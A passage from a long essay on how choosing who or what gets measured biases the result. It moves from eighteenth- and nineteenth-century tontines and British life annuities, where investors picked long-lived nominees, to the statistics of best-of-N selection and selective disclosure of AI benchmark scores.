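*From Tontine to the Guillotine* (2015), a blog post that reprints an *Irish Times* piece, gives different numbers. It reports that the Genevans invested £50,000, though the 710 shares cost £71,000, and that 64 per cent of their girls were alive forty years later, against 42 per cent of the other nominees of their age. Li and Rothschild trace the survival figures to earlier historians, who counted 32 of the 50 girls and 461 of all 1,091 nominees in the class alive in 1837, sixty years after the tontine began. Sixty years is much more plausible than forty. The tontine's payment books record 866 deaths in this class from the end of 1802 onwards, so a count of 461 in 1817 would mean that nearly half the survivors had died in fifteen years, most of them in their thirties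 and forties.

### Testing whether the Genevan nominees lived longer

Li and Rothschild used the original records. Books from the 1770s list each nominee's name, age, sex, residence and number of shares. The payment books list deaths twice a year, but they start only in December 1802, after the British Parliament had taken over the tontines. Of the 200 nominees in the youngest class of 1777 who died before that December, 96 have no recorded date of death.

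A permutation test can show whether a difference in survival is larger than luck would produce. It is like writing each nominee's date of death on a card, shuffling the cards and dealing them out again at random, so that any gap between Genevans and others is due to chance. Li and Rothschild did the equivalent 10,000 times and compared the results with the real gap. To be safe, they treated everyone who died before 1802 as tied for last place. Fewer than one deal in a hundred gave the Genevans an advantage as large as the real one.

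They then repeated the exercise but exchanged cards only between nominees of the same sex and age at nomination. If the syndicates had gained only by picking small girls, the random deals would have shown a similar gap, because each girl would have received the dates of another small girl. Yet only about one deal in a hundred produced a gap as large as the real one. The Genevan nominees, and the 50 girls in particular, had outlived other children of their own age and sex.

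Results from the small classes deserve less attention. In the 1773 class for older nominees, only two of the 84 were Genevan. They happened to be the third and twelfth longest-lived, which makes their survival statistically significant at the 1 percent level, but two people are too few to show that they were chosen by a method.

### What the syndicate gained, and from whom

Li and Rothschild converted years of life into money by calculating the present value of the payments on each share at 7.5 per cent interest. For each of the 96 missing dates of death, they used the date of another nominee of the same age, sex and group who had also died before 1802. The last column of the table shows the calculation repeated with dates of death shuffled among nominees of the same age and sex to equalise mortality.

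| Nominees under twenty, 1777 | Shares | Present value per £1 | With mortality equalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syndicate's 50 girls | 710 | £1.053 | £1.021 |
| Other Genevans | 191 | £1.000 | £0.989 |
| Non-Genevans | 1,375 | £0.971 | £0.989 |
| Whole class | 2,276 | £0.999 | £0.999 |

A perpetual payment of 7.5 per cent would be worth exactly £1, and since a tontine pays the same total until the last nominee dies, the class as a whole received almost that much. The syndicate's shares were worth about 8 per cent more than the non-Genevan ones. Compared with the class average, the syndicate gained about £3,860 and the non-Genevan subscribers lost about £3,850, so almost all of the syndicate's gain came from the other subscribers. Li and Rothschild stress this redistribution in their published 2020 version, but the figures here come from their fuller 2016 working paper.

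Each non-Genevan share lost about £2.80 on £100, spread over more than ninety years of payments. Probably few subscribers noticed. A French official could at least see the Treasury's annuity bill every year, but to detect the loss an Irish subscriber would have had to compare the survival of Genevan girls with that of everyone else.

### Visible and hidden traits

Earlier historians had emphasised the bankers' choice of young girls. The issuer could read a nominee's age and sex in its own books and could have used them to set the price, but it could not see family longevity or a doctor's good opinion. Li and Rothschild expected age and sex to matter and were somewhat surprised to find that most of the syndicate's advantage came from lower mortality among girls of a given age.

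When they equalise mortality, the gap between the syndicate and the non-Genevans shrinks from 8.2 pence in the pound to 3.3. Taken at face value, this means that age and sex account for about two fifths of the advantage, and hidden traits or later care for the other three fifths. But this split is very imprecise. Random shuffles among all the nominees produce a gap larger than 3.3 pence about one time in five, so age and sex may have contributed nothing. They may also have contributed more than two fifths. The 3.3 pence may also be too high, because the syndicate's girls were a good part of the small girls in the class, so shuffling within that group assigns some of their own long lives back to them.

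Deparcieux's table suggests why extreme youth helped so little. It gives a three-year-old a 79 per cent chance of living another twenty years and an eight-year-old 83 per cent, because the younger child has some dangerous years ahead. The eight-year-old is still slightly more likely to be alive after forty years, and the three-year-old has the better chance only after more than fifty. After sixty years the three-year-old's chance is 42 per cent and the eight-year-old's 38, but at 7.5 per cent interest a pound due in sixty years is worth little more than a penny today. Inoculation may have made three a better age to choose than it was in Deparcieux's time, but the rival subscribers had mostly named children too.

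The French annuities strongly rewarded choosing a child because they cost the same for a child as for a grandparent. The Irish tontine removed most of that reward by grouping nominees by age, even though the age class spanned twenty years. Subscribers could still gain an advantage by choosing children for their health and family history. An issuer can deal with age by grouping nominees or charging more for some of them, but it can't do the same for a trait that only the subscriber's doctor knows about.

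### Selection, care, or a healthier city

The missing records are a limited problem. Li and Rothschild compared the recorded deaths before 1802 with a mortality table for the English town of Carlisle. The deaths were spread over the years in a similar way, except that there may have been too few in the first four or five, which they attribute to subscribers avoiding sick children. The missing dates could still distort the comparison between Genevans and other nominees if clerks recorded the two groups' deaths differently, which can't be checked. But the shuffling tests that ignore every date before 1802 also show that the Genevans lived longer.

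The cause is much less certain, because the records do not separate the effect of selection from that of later care. Children in Geneva may also have lived longer than children in Ireland and Britain regardless of who chose them, and there are no good mortality tables from the period to check this.

The best evidence for skill in choosing nominees comes from comparing the 50 girls with the other Genevan nominees in their class. The girls lived longer, and chance would produce such a difference between children of the same age and sex only about three times in a hundred. The financial evidence is weaker. The syndicate's shares were worth 5 pence in the pound more than those of other Genevans, but a larger gap would arise by chance about one time in ten. Even a firm result would not show whether the girls did better because doctors chose them well or because they received better care, since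 they were well known in Geneva and their investors had every reason to keep them healthy.

Only the 1777 class for older nominees has a complete record of deaths. Its 28 Genevans were nearly all men, and no known syndicate had chosen them. Their shares were worth £1.015 in the pound, against £0.970 for the others. This might mean that Genevans generally lived longer, but with so few people, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in three.

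## Nominees drawn by lot in 1789 and picked lives under the Life Annuity Act of 1808

The Genevan syndicate's girls outlived other children of their age and sex, but the Irish tontine had no randomly drawn nominees to compare them with. Britain acquired such a comparison group in 1790, when the Treasury had to find nominees for a tontine's unsold shares. From 1808 the British state also sold life annuities on nominees chosen by the buyer. It lost money at first because it mispriced them. After it corrected the prices, investors looked for people who would outlive the new average.

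### A tontine that did not sell

The terms of the 1789 tontine appeared that September in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper. The government wanted to raise £1,002,500 by selling 10,000 shares at £100 5s each. The tontine had six age classes, and the basic yearly payment rose from a little over £4 a share for nominees under twenty to £5 12s for those sixty and over. Subscribers could name almost anyone, although those born in Britain had to name someone else born there.

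According to The Gazette, subscribers could also apply to replace a nominee at any time until 10 October 1790, so a child who fell ill in the first year need not have stayed on the list. A subscriber who overstated a nominee's age, to get a higher rate and a place in a class of older nominees, forfeited the share. But anyone could put an older nominee in the youngest class, since only that subscriber would lose by it.

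Dealers took the whole issue, hoping to resell it at a profit, but sold less than half. In 1790 Parliament let them exchange the unsold shares for an annuity lasting a fixed 69½ years. If those shares had left the tontine, its last survivors would have inherited much less income. So the Treasury kept the exchanged shares in the tontine "on the part of the public", in the words of *A list of the nominees appointed by the Lords Commissioners* (1792), and found nominees for them.

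*Annuities*, the *Britannica* article of 1842, describes how officials drew the nominees by lot in 1789. Parliament specified who could go on the lists, including peers with their children and grandchildren, baronets, lords of manors, magistrates and their children, beneficed clergy, fellows of colleges, governors of three charitable foundations, and members of the Amicable, a life assurance society. Officials sorted the names by age into six boxes, one for each class, and drew tickets until the classes were in the same proportions as among the subscribers' own nominees.

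The Treasury had a stake in the outcome, because the public's shares earned more if the drawn nominees lived long. The lot prevented it from picking individuals, but whoever writes the lists still decides what kind of person can be drawn. The same difficulty arises when outsiders select AI models.

### Chosen and drawn nominees 37 years later

Finlaison followed both groups until 1826, and *Annuities* reports his totals.

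| | Chosen by subscribers | Drawn by lot |
|---|---|---|
| Nominees | 3,518 | 4,831 |
| Dead by 1826 | 1,315 | 1,823 |
| Percentage dead | 37.4 | 37.7 |

The gap is about a third of a percentage point, and with groups of this size, chance alone would often produce a gap of one point and occasionally one of two. *Annuities* adds that the values of annuities on the two groups, which take account of age, were also very close. It concludes that this shows "how little advantage the contributors derived from choosing their nominees", beyond what they gained from the social classes the nominees came from.

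The groups differed in two ways that could have hidden or created an advantage. Subscribers had named considerably more women than men, while the lot produced considerably more men, because most of the people on the lists were male. Women lived longer, and at 4 per cent interest Finlaison valued £1 a year for life at £18.61 on a woman of twenty and £17.30 on a man of the same age. If women made up six in ten of the chosen nominees and four in ten of the drawn ones, this difference alone would have made annuities on the chosen group about 1.5 per cent more valuable. According to *Annuities*, the two groups would probably have agreed even more closely with equal proportions of men and women. Judging by the death counts, the drawn nominees may even have survived slightly better than chosen nominees of the same sex.

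The lists, however, favoured the drawn nominees. A lot covering the whole country would have included labourers and the sick poor, whom the chosen nominees would surely have outlived. The comparison therefore measures what choice added among people who were already comfortable, if the subscribers' nominees came from similar circles. That is plausible, since the subscribers could spend £100 on a share. But if their nominees were on average less prosperous than peers and clergymen, careful choice may have offset that disadvantage.

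Care and fraud should also have favoured the chosen nominees, since private subscribers stood to gain if they lived, but neither made a visible difference to the totals.

Most of these subscribers probably did not try very hard to pick long-lived nominees. The Gazette had urged parents and guardians to name the infants in their charge, and *Annuities* remarks that fondness for friends and relatives biased people's judgement. A few skilful investors could also go unnoticed in the totals. If a tenth of the chosen nominees had died at a rate a fifth lower than the rest, the death rate of the whole group would have fallen by less than one percentage point. The lot shows that ordinary subscribers gained little from choosing their nominees, but it is weak evidence about professionals such as the Genevan bankers.

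### The wrong price for women

In 1808 almost all of Britain's national debt consisted of Consols, bonds that paid 3 per cent a year for ever. Parliament wanted to replace some of them with payments that would eventually stop, so it let holders exchange Consols for life annuities. According to Rothschild's *Adverse Selection in Annuity Markets* (2007), the price depended on the market price of Consols and the nominee's age, and was calculated using death rates from the Northampton table and a margin of 2 per cent.

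Buyers could name other people, within limits that happened to rule out the Genevan scheme. The *Life Annuities Act 1808* allowed no nominee under 35, and buyers who named someone else had to choose a native and resident of the United Kingdom. It also capped the annuities on one life at £1,000 a year. But the prices took no account of sex or health.

The price tables in the *Life Annuities Act 1808* show how much that mattered. When £100 of Consols cost £75, they yielded 4 per cent, the same interest rate used for the values that *Annuities* reprints from Finlaison's later work on government nominees. The table compares what the government charged for £1 a year with what Finlaison later thought it was worth.

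| Nominee's age | Price in 1808 | Value on a man | Value on a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | £12.82 | £13.80 | £15.27 |
| 55 | £10.64 | £11.04 | £12.79 |
| 65 | £8.24 | £8.22 | £9.58 |
| 75 | £5.40 | £5.41 | £6.26 |

The price for a man of 65 was about right, while an annuity on a woman of 65 cost about 14 per cent less than it was worth. The true losses were probably a little larger, because the government also paid a quarter of a year's income when the nominee died. Of the 6,892 people nominated between 1808 and the start of 1826, 70 per cent were women. Most of the loss therefore came from the nominee's sex, a trait that officials could see on every application, whereas in France that trait had been age.

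Some buyers also selected for health. According to a Victorian history of life assurance quoted by Rothschild, insurance offices profited by buying the annuities and reselling them. The commissioners of Greenwich Hospital, a home for naval veterans, bought large annuities on their healthiest pensioners.

Rothschild's first statistical result is that the early nominees lived longer than the Northampton table predicted, by about 0.6 years for men and 1.5 for women. This is weaker evidence of selection than it seems. Rothschild, like the government, treats the table as a fair picture of the population, but *Annuities* argues that such tables, calculated from burial records alone, overstated mortality even among the general public. At the Equitable, a large life assurance society, fewer than half as many members died in their thirties as the Northampton table predicted. Nominees could therefore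 live longer than predicted even if nobody had chosen them well, and women would do so anyway because the table combined the sexes.

### Finlaison's new prices

Members of Parliament suspected early on that the prices were too low, and Finlaison is said to have told the Chancellor of the Exchequer that the state was losing £8,000 a month. Rothschild dates the government's first active step to 1823, when Parliament commissioned Finlaison to study the nominees' actual death rates. He drew on the three Irish tontines, the tontine of 1789 and the annuities sold since 1808. His 1829 report contained 21 sets of death rates. The government based its new prices on two of them, one for each sex, and resumed sales at those prices after a brief suspension.

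The new tables corrected the estimate of the average age at death. Rothschild finds that they predict this average to within a few days for the nominees of 1808 to 1826. A close fit is expected, since Finlaison built the tables partly from data on the same people.

Buyers noticed that annuities on women's lives now cost more, and the share of men among nominees rose from 30 per cent to nearly 42 per cent. Without the men whom officials later identified as speculators' choices, it rose to about 37 per cent. Rothschild had expected such a shift, because a single price for both sexes had made annuities on women's lives the better bargain.

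Smith (1866), in *The Late Mr. Finlaison's Tables*, later recalculated the male death rates using Finlaison's published smoothing methods. At almost every age he checked, he found a higher chance of survival than Finlaison had, and he wondered whether "some unexplained reason" lay behind the large gap between the sexes. If Smith was right, annuities on men were too cheap even for buyers who made no effort to choose. Rothschild's check suggests that any such error was small on average for the early male nominees, but it could have been larger at particular ages.

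### The search for healthy old men

The first price list gave everyone aged 75 or over the same rate. This was unfair to a buyer of 85 but safe for the Treasury, because buyers had little reason to name anyone that old. Under the new prices, the rate kept rising after 75. According to the magazine Financial History (2025), buyers could now name people up to the age of 90, including strangers. At that age, £100 bought £62 a year, and if the nominee lived for fifteen months, the buyer got the money back with interest.

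Rothschild explains why Finlaison's rates were wrong for these buyers. So few people had named anyone over 75 under the old rules that his figures for the very old came from nominees whom buyers had chosen when they were younger. A man chosen for his good health at 60 could be as frail as anyone else his age by 85. In 1830, however, an investor could have a doctor examine a man of 85 before buying an annuity on his life. Finlaison's average was accurate enough for old nominees in general, but not for men whom a doctor had just found healthy.

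Agents searched the countryside for vigorous old men who could prove their age. Investors paid local surgeons and clergymen to look after them, so some of the extra years the men lived may have come from this care. Rothschild thinks that in annuity markets a contract rarely changes how long people live, and treats this case as an exception.

### Measuring the speculators' advantage

In 1860 Finlaison's son, Alexander Glen Finlaison, published a second report on the annuities. It listed separately three groups of men whom "those parties who speculated in life annuities" had named as nominees after 1828. When named, 353 were aged 59 to 64, 288 were aged 73 to 84, and 34 were aged 85 to 92.

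The report gives each group's ages at nomination, the ages of those who had died, and the ages of those still alive. It does not link them, so nobody can tell when a particular man of 62 entered the list or what became of him. Rothschild therefore compares averages. A computer simulation gives every nominee a random lifespan from Finlaison's table and records the average age at death. Repeating this 4,000 times shows what average to expect if nominees die at the table's rates, and how much it varies by luck. Rothschild's second estimate uses the actual ages of those who died and simulates only the remaining lives of the survivors. If the second average is higher than the first by more than luck would explain, the nominees lived longer than the table predicts.

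Of the 353 men in the youngest group, 298 (84 per cent) were alive in May 1854. That figure means little without knowing how long ago they were named. The men averaged 62 when named, and the survivors averaged 67 and a half at the end of 1850, so a typical survivor had been on the list for about nine years by May 1854. Rothschild's test allows for the time since naming.

The next table compares the results with Finlaison's prices. The ordinary groups cover everyone named from 1808 to 1850 whom the report did not list as a speculator's nominee. The last column shows the extra years as a percentage of the years of life after nomination that Finlaison's table predicted.

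| Nominees | Number | Extra years lived | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary women | 10,595 | 0.3 | 2–3% |
| Ordinary men | 5,542 | 1.0 | 7–11% |
| Speculators' men, 59–64 | 353 | 2.9 | 23–123% |
| Speculators' men, 73–84 | 288 | 1.3 | 25% |
| Speculators' men, 85–92 | 34 | 1.7 | 94% |

Even the smallest of these differences, for ordinary women, would arise by chance only about once in ten thousand trials. According to the table, the men over 85 had less than two years to live, but they lived about three and a half, so the government paid investors for nearly twice as long as it had planned.

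The range for the youngest group is wide because most of its men were still alive. The lower figure assumes that the survivors would die at the table's rates from then on, and the higher figure assumes that they would keep their advantage for life. Even at the lower figure, the group did at least twice as well against the table as ordinary men.

The division between speculators and everyone else is imperfect. The ordinary groups include speculators' nominees from before 1828 and any later ones whom officials missed. They also mix buyers who named themselves with buyers who named a relative. Missed speculators would make ordinary buyers look more selective than they were. But if officials recognised speculators partly by how long their nominees lived, that would exaggerate the gap between the groups.

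The ordinary nominees' results may not be entirely due to selection either. Finlaison's death rates came from people who lived between the 1770s and the 1820s. If health improved afterwards, later nominees would have lived longer than his rates implied even without selection. But better health nationwide would have helped both kinds of nominee, so it cannot easily explain why the speculators' men did so much better than the rest.

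Ordinary men outlived their table by more than ordinary women did, which Rothschild attributes to the old prices. These were the same for both sexes, so a speculator would usually have named women. Finlaison's female table therefore already contained many picked lives, more than the male table, and later buyers found it harder to beat. Since the nominees from before 1826 matched their tables almost exactly, the men named later must account for nearly all of the men's extra life, and their average gain was probably closer to a year and a half than to one year.

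### Why a corrected price did not end the selection

In theory, repeated price increases can destroy a market in what economists call a death spiral. The issuer raises its price because buyers live longer than average. The least healthy buyers then leave, those who remain live longer still, and the issuer has to raise the price again.

Rothschild illustrates it with a simple model in which people buy annuities only on their own lives and the interest rate is zero. Each person knows their yearly chance of surviving, *s*, and on average will collect *s*/(1 − *s*) yearly payments. For each £1 it receives, the issuer breaks even by paying £1 a year divided by the average number of payments its customers will collect. People's chances are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. If the maximum is 0.85, 99 per cent of people still buy. If it is 0.999, a few people will live for a very long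 time, so the issuer can offer only 17 pence a year. About 63 per cent of people then refuse to buy. The issuer cuts the payment to less than 7 pence, another 20 per cent leave, and in the end only about 1 per cent still buy.

The British market did not collapse in this way. Buyers named an average of 268 women a year before 1826 and 241 a year afterwards, even though annuities on women had become much more expensive. Rothschild cautiously concludes that further corrections would probably not have driven most ordinary buyers away.

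Unlike the model's buyers, who cannot exchange themselves for somebody healthier, a speculator may name anyone and can respond to a higher price by searching harder for a healthy nominee. Finlaison's prices roughly matched the value of an annuity on the average nominee of each age and sex, but every age still included men who would live much longer than average. To leave speculators no profit, the government would have had to set its price for the healthiest man of that age an agent could find, and an ordinary buyer would have been foolish to pay that much.

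Financial History reports that the government instead tightened the rules periodically, and that investors kept finding ways to profit. The ages in the 1860 report support this. At least two thirds of the survivors in the youngest speculative group must have entered the list in 1840 or later, more than ten years after the new prices. None of the group was older than 64 when named, which may reflect a new age limit. If so, speculators responded to the limit by naming younger men.

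A more direct remedy was to stop buyers from naming strangers. The Irish Statute Book's *Government Annuities Act, 1853*, did this for the annuities of £4 to £30 a year that the state sold to savings-bank depositors. Each annuity had to be in the sole name of the person whose life it depended on and who benefited from it. Trustees with no interest of their own could, however, hold one for women, minors and people unable to manage their affairs. An investor therefore gained nothing by finding a hardy old man in a distant village. Buyers could still act on what they knew about their own health, but in Rothschild's figures ordinary buyers cost the government far less per nominee than speculators did.

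## What choosing the subject does to the result: statistics and economics

Tontine subscribers had to choose nominees before anyone knew how long those people would live, whereas an AI developer can often choose which evaluations to report after seeing the results. Only the developer can therefore expect to benefit from luck, by picking the evaluations that happened to go well.

### Choosing before or after the result

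If the signs a subscriber used to choose a nominee had nothing to do with lifespan, the subscriber would gain nothing on average by choosing. Some subscribers would still be lucky, but nobody could plan on it. The 1777 syndicate had good reason to expect an advantage only if its girls were likely to live longer.

A developer that chooses after the test doesn't need such signs. Suppose it tests ten identical copies of a model, each on a different random set of questions. The scores will vary by luck, and the highest will be above the average even though no copy is better than the others.

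Tontine rules mostly prevented this kind of choice. The closest exceptions were the first-year replacements of 1789 and, if Milevsky's suspicions are right, the swapped names of 1693.

### How much the best of N gains

Suppose a developer has N variants. A variant's true quality is the average score it would get over endless repeats of the test with new questions. True quality has a standard deviation of *t* across variants. (Standard deviation measures spread; in a normal, or bell-shaped, distribution, about two thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean.) Each test adds a random error with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. Suppose also that all the true qualities and errors are normally distributed and independent of one another.

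The squares of independent standard deviations add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(*t*² + *s*²). On average, the highest of N scores exceeds the mean by

*e*(N) × √(*t*² + *s*²),

where *e*(N) is the expected highest of N draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the exact formula. For a draw of *x* to be the highest, the other N − 1 draws must all be lower, which has probability Φ(*x*)^(N−1) if Φ(*x*) is the chance that one draw is below *x*. Any of the N draws can be the highest, so

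*e*(N) = N ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)^(N−1) φ(*x*) d*x*,

where φ is the height of the bell curve at *x*. This gives 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. The gain grows slowly, and the eleventh to twenty-seventh variants together add less than the second one alone.

If *t* is 20 points and *s* is 10, the scores have a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4 points, and the best of ten will score about 34 points above the average variant. A high score usually reflects both high quality and a lucky error, and on average each contributes in proportion to its squared standard deviation. Quality accounts for 400 of the 500, or 80 per cent, so about 27.5 of the 34 points come from quality and 7 from chance.

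| Variants tested | Reported gain | Real part | Chance part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.6 | 10.1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 26.0 | 20.8 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 34.4 | 27.5 | 6.9 |
| 27 | 44.7 | 35.7 | 8.9 |

Arbuzov (2026) derives the chance part directly in *Decision System Engineering*, a study of how errors pass through hiring panels, peer review and model rankings. The formula is √(*V*(1 − λ)) × *e*(N), where *V* is the variance of the error and λ is the share of the scores' variation that reflects true quality. With *V* at 100 and λ at 0.8, the result is again 6.9.

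Readers cannot tell from the reported gain alone how much of it is real. If the variants differed by only 10 points and the test error were 20, the best of ten would still gain 34 points, but 27.5 of them would be due to chance. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulates a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. By the formula, that gain would correspond to scores with a standard deviation of about 65.

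Chance matters most when the candidates are nearly equal. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options, the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, this average falls to 0.54, and if they are three apart, it falls to 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which fixed a simulation error that had made the curse look much smaller in the original article (0.22 instead of 0.54 in the middle case).

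The same effect works against a developer that measures carefully. In Arbuzov's version, ten bidders value the same object and one knows its exact worth. That bidder makes the highest estimate only if the other nine all estimate too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Likewise, if ten developers had equally good models and one published an exact score, that developer would almost never come first.

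### How far to trust the formula

The assumption of normality has a moderate effect on the result. With normally distributed scores, the best of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The figure would be 1.93 if the scores followed an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, and 1.42 if they were spread evenly between two limits.

The assumption that the scores are independent is more doubtful, because variants of one model have a lot in common. If half of the variance came from something that raised or lowered all ten scores equally, such as an unusually easy set of questions, that half would not help the developer choose between them, and the expected gain would fall from 34 points to 24. A developer may therefore gain much less from choosing among ten slightly different versions of one model than among ten models it trained separately.

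### What users get, and what a fresh test removes

If the developer releases the variant that scored best, users get a model 27.5 points better than the average variant. Choosing that variant improved the product, and only the 7 points due to chance are misleading. But if the developer publishes the best score and releases the variant that came second, users get a model about 18 points better than average, and the published score is 16 or 17 points too high. If it releases a variant chosen without regard to the scores, all 34 points are misleading. The same problem can arise if the developer changes the winning model between the test and the release.

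Testing the winner again removes, on average, the part of its score that was due to chance. Its quality is still 27.5 points above the mean, but its earlier luck does not carry over, so its expected second score is 7 points lower than the first. The second test needs new questions, because if the luck came from questions that happened to suit the model, reusing them would mostly reproduce it. The developer also has to publish the second score whatever it is, because choosing the better of two scores would reintroduce selection bias.

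A tontine included this fresh test because, although the subscriber may have been too optimistic about a healthy-looking child, the payments depended on how long the child lived after nomination. Suppose lifespans have a standard deviation of 20 years, and a doctor's judgement of ten children has a correlation of 0.2 with how long they live (0 would mean no relation, and 1 a perfect one). The doctor's favourite would actually live about six years longer (0.2 × 20 × 1.54) than a child picked at random, on average. Someone who could wait until all ten had died and then name the longest-lived would gain about 31 years on average without any medical knowledge.

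In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of chance on real AI leaderboards. For each of 14 benchmarks, they randomly split the tasks in half 200 times, each time ranking the models on one half and scoring them again on the other. The leader's average scores on the two halves differed by 2.38 percentage points. A statistical correction calculated only from the half used for ranking reduced the difference to 0.73 points. Scores on half a benchmark have about 1.4 times the error of scores on a full one, so the effect on the published rankings should be smaller.

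On a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks, the correction lowered the score of the two joint leaders from 79.2 to 78.3 per cent. Seven of the 13 new records on this benchmark in 2025 had raised the top score by less than that 0.9-point drop. Ranking the 173 entries was enough to favour the lucky ones, even though no developer had picked the winner. Xu and colleagues do not try to correct for developers withholding results, which could inflate the scores further.

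Longer tests also reduce the winner's inflation. Xu and colleagues calculate that if the leading models are equally good, halving it takes about four times as many tasks. In the example with *t* at 20, four times as many tasks would halve *s* to 5 and reduce the chance part from 6.9 points to 1.9, because real differences would decide the choice more often.

### What a reader can infer

A reader who knows the average quality of the developer's variants can judge the winner without knowing N. Suppose the average is 1,200 points and the published score is 1,234. If *t* is 20 and *s* is 10, the reader should keep 80 per cent of the 34-point difference and estimate the winner's quality at about 1,227. This estimate is the same whether the developer tested one variant or fifty, because the other scores add no information about this variant. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of adjustment,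 which moves each estimate towards what the reader expected beforehand.

Usually, however, the reader does not know the average and has to work it out from the published score. How much N matters then depends on the question. To estimate the quality of the winning variant, the reader subtracts the part of the gain due to chance, which is 2.5 points for two variants and 8.9 for 27. A wrong guess about N within that range changes this estimate by at most about six points. To estimate how good the developer's variants typically are, the reader subtracts the entire gain, which is 12.6 points for two variants and 44.7 for 27. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes the general point that, in randomised experiments, the best correction for selection depends on what the decision-maker wants to know.

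If the developer hides N, a published score of 1,234 could come from a typical variant or from the best of ten whose average is 1,200. Even with better statistics, readers cannot tell which from that score alone.

### Should readers treat silence as bad news?

Economists argue that sellers will reveal what they know even if no law makes them. Suppose AI models' quality scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each developer knows its model's score and can withhold it but not falsify it. If nobody published, buyers would assume a score of 50. Developers with scores above 50 would then publish. The rest would average 25, so those between 25 and 50 would publish too, and so on until only the very worst had nothing to gain by publishing.

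Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a version of this for a salesman with several pieces of information about a product. The buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman withholds, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything relevant. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman, who also published on the subject in 1981, with essentially the same argument. The argument requires that communication cost nothing and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something.

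Readers of AI test results often can't detect this, because they don't know which tests the developer ran. In the example, if half of the developers have no score to publish and buyers can't tell which half, a developer that publishes nothing may simply have no score. Buyers therefore value it at about 41. Developers that score below 41 withhold their scores, and buyers can't distinguish them from those that never ran the test. Even if nine in ten developers have a score, those that score below 24 can still withhold it undetected.

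Costs can also keep developers from disclosing their results. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure can occur despite a cost, but only if the cost never exceeds the value disclosed. If publishing cost the equivalent of 10 points in the example, developers scoring below 20 would stay silent. For an AI developer, the cost might include revealing something useful to competitors.

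Sometimes the silent party has good news. In *False Modesty*, the audience has some information of its own, and the weakest of those with good news are the most eager to announce it. Announcing it can therefore make someone look mediocre. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite a study in which restaurants with the best hygiene ratings did not display them, while those with somewhat lower ratings did, to stand out from worse ones. A well-regarded developer might likewise see no need to publish a routine result.

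Finally, buyers may not be as suspicious as the argument requires. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of markets for AI systems, notes that disclosure is often incomplete and that suppliers can emphasise favourable benchmarks while saying little about limitations or safety risks.

Best-of-N selection differs slightly from silence because the developer publishes one score and withholds the others. Milgrom also models this case, with a buyer who knows that the salesman has N facts but can take in only a few. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Milgrom suggests studying cases where the buyer cannot verify N, but leaves this to others.

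If N is hidden and readers assume that every developer tests ten variants, they will underrate by about 34 points the typical variant of a developer that tested only one. That developer can't prove that it tested only one, so it has a reason to test ten as well.

### When selected results tell readers more

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, show that a result the developer picked can be at least as informative as a random one if the reader knows how many results the developer had to choose from. One of their examples is the French *agrégation*, a competitive examination for teachers. Candidates draw two subjects at random and choose the one they prefer. The examiners know that each candidate picked the better subject and can mark accordingly.

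In the model, each result equals an unknown quantity, such as the candidate's ability, plus random variation, and the sender reports the highest result. For AI, the unknown quantity could be the quality of a developer's typical variant, and the random variation would include both real differences between variants and test error.

If the variation is normally distributed, selection helps the reader. The highest of ten results is much higher than a single random one, but it is also more predictable, with a standard deviation only 0.59 times as large, because very few results lie far out in the tail. In the example with *t* at 20 and *s* at 10, a reader who subtracts 34 points from the best of ten can estimate the typical variant with a standard error of 13 points, compared with 22 from one random variant. The standard error for the quality of the winning variant itself improves only slightly,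 from 10 points to 9.3.

When the variation is exponential, selection harms the reader. Most results are a little below average and a few are extremely high, so the highest of ten depends heavily on whether one of those few turned up. The standard deviation of that highest result is 1.24 times that of a single result. The Gumbel distribution lies between the two cases, and under it selection raises the reported result by a fixed amount and leaves its spread unchanged.

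The next table applies this to a reader who has to accept or reject a developer. A good developer's typical variant is two standard deviations better than a poor one's. The reader sets the passing score so that 10 per cent of poor developers pass, and the table shows how many good developers fail.

| Variation | One random result | Best of ten, number known |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 24% | 1% |
| Exponential | 26% | 45% |

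Test error on a long benchmark should be close to normally distributed, because the score is an average over many questions, but real differences between variants may not be. If most training runs give similar models and an occasional one turns out far better, the upper tail of those differences may be long enough for selection to do harm.

All of this depends on the reader knowing how many results the developer chose from. A reader who thinks the best of ten is a single random result will leave the passing score where it was and accept 65 per cent of poor developers instead of 10 per cent, whatever the shape of the distribution. Di Tillio and colleagues find that a little uncertainty about the number does not reverse the benefit of selection, but that greater uncertainty tends to harm the reader, and they leave its exact effect as an open problem. A reader who doesn't expect selection is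 not always worse off, because accepting more poor developers also means rejecting fewer good ones. But as the hidden number grows, such a reader ends up accepting almost everyone.

Di Tillio and colleagues also show that a reader can benefit from letting the sender select a result without revealing how many there were. If extra tests are cheap enough and the variation is normally distributed, the sender will run many, the reader will expect this, and one selected result can be worth more to the reader than a random sample that is costly to examine. The reader must correctly guess how many tests the sender would find worth running, and an outsider who knows little about a developer's costs and motives may guess badly.

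Selection by a fixed pass mark is less helpful. Suppose a developer keeps testing variants until one exceeds the mark, then publishes that score without the number of attempts. Di Tillio and colleagues show that cutting off the low results makes a published score less informative than one chosen at random, even when the variation follows a normal distribution. If the developer publishes only the fact that it passed, the reader learns nothing, because a poor developer would also pass with enough attempts.

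## Choosing prompts, test items and user groups in AI evaluations

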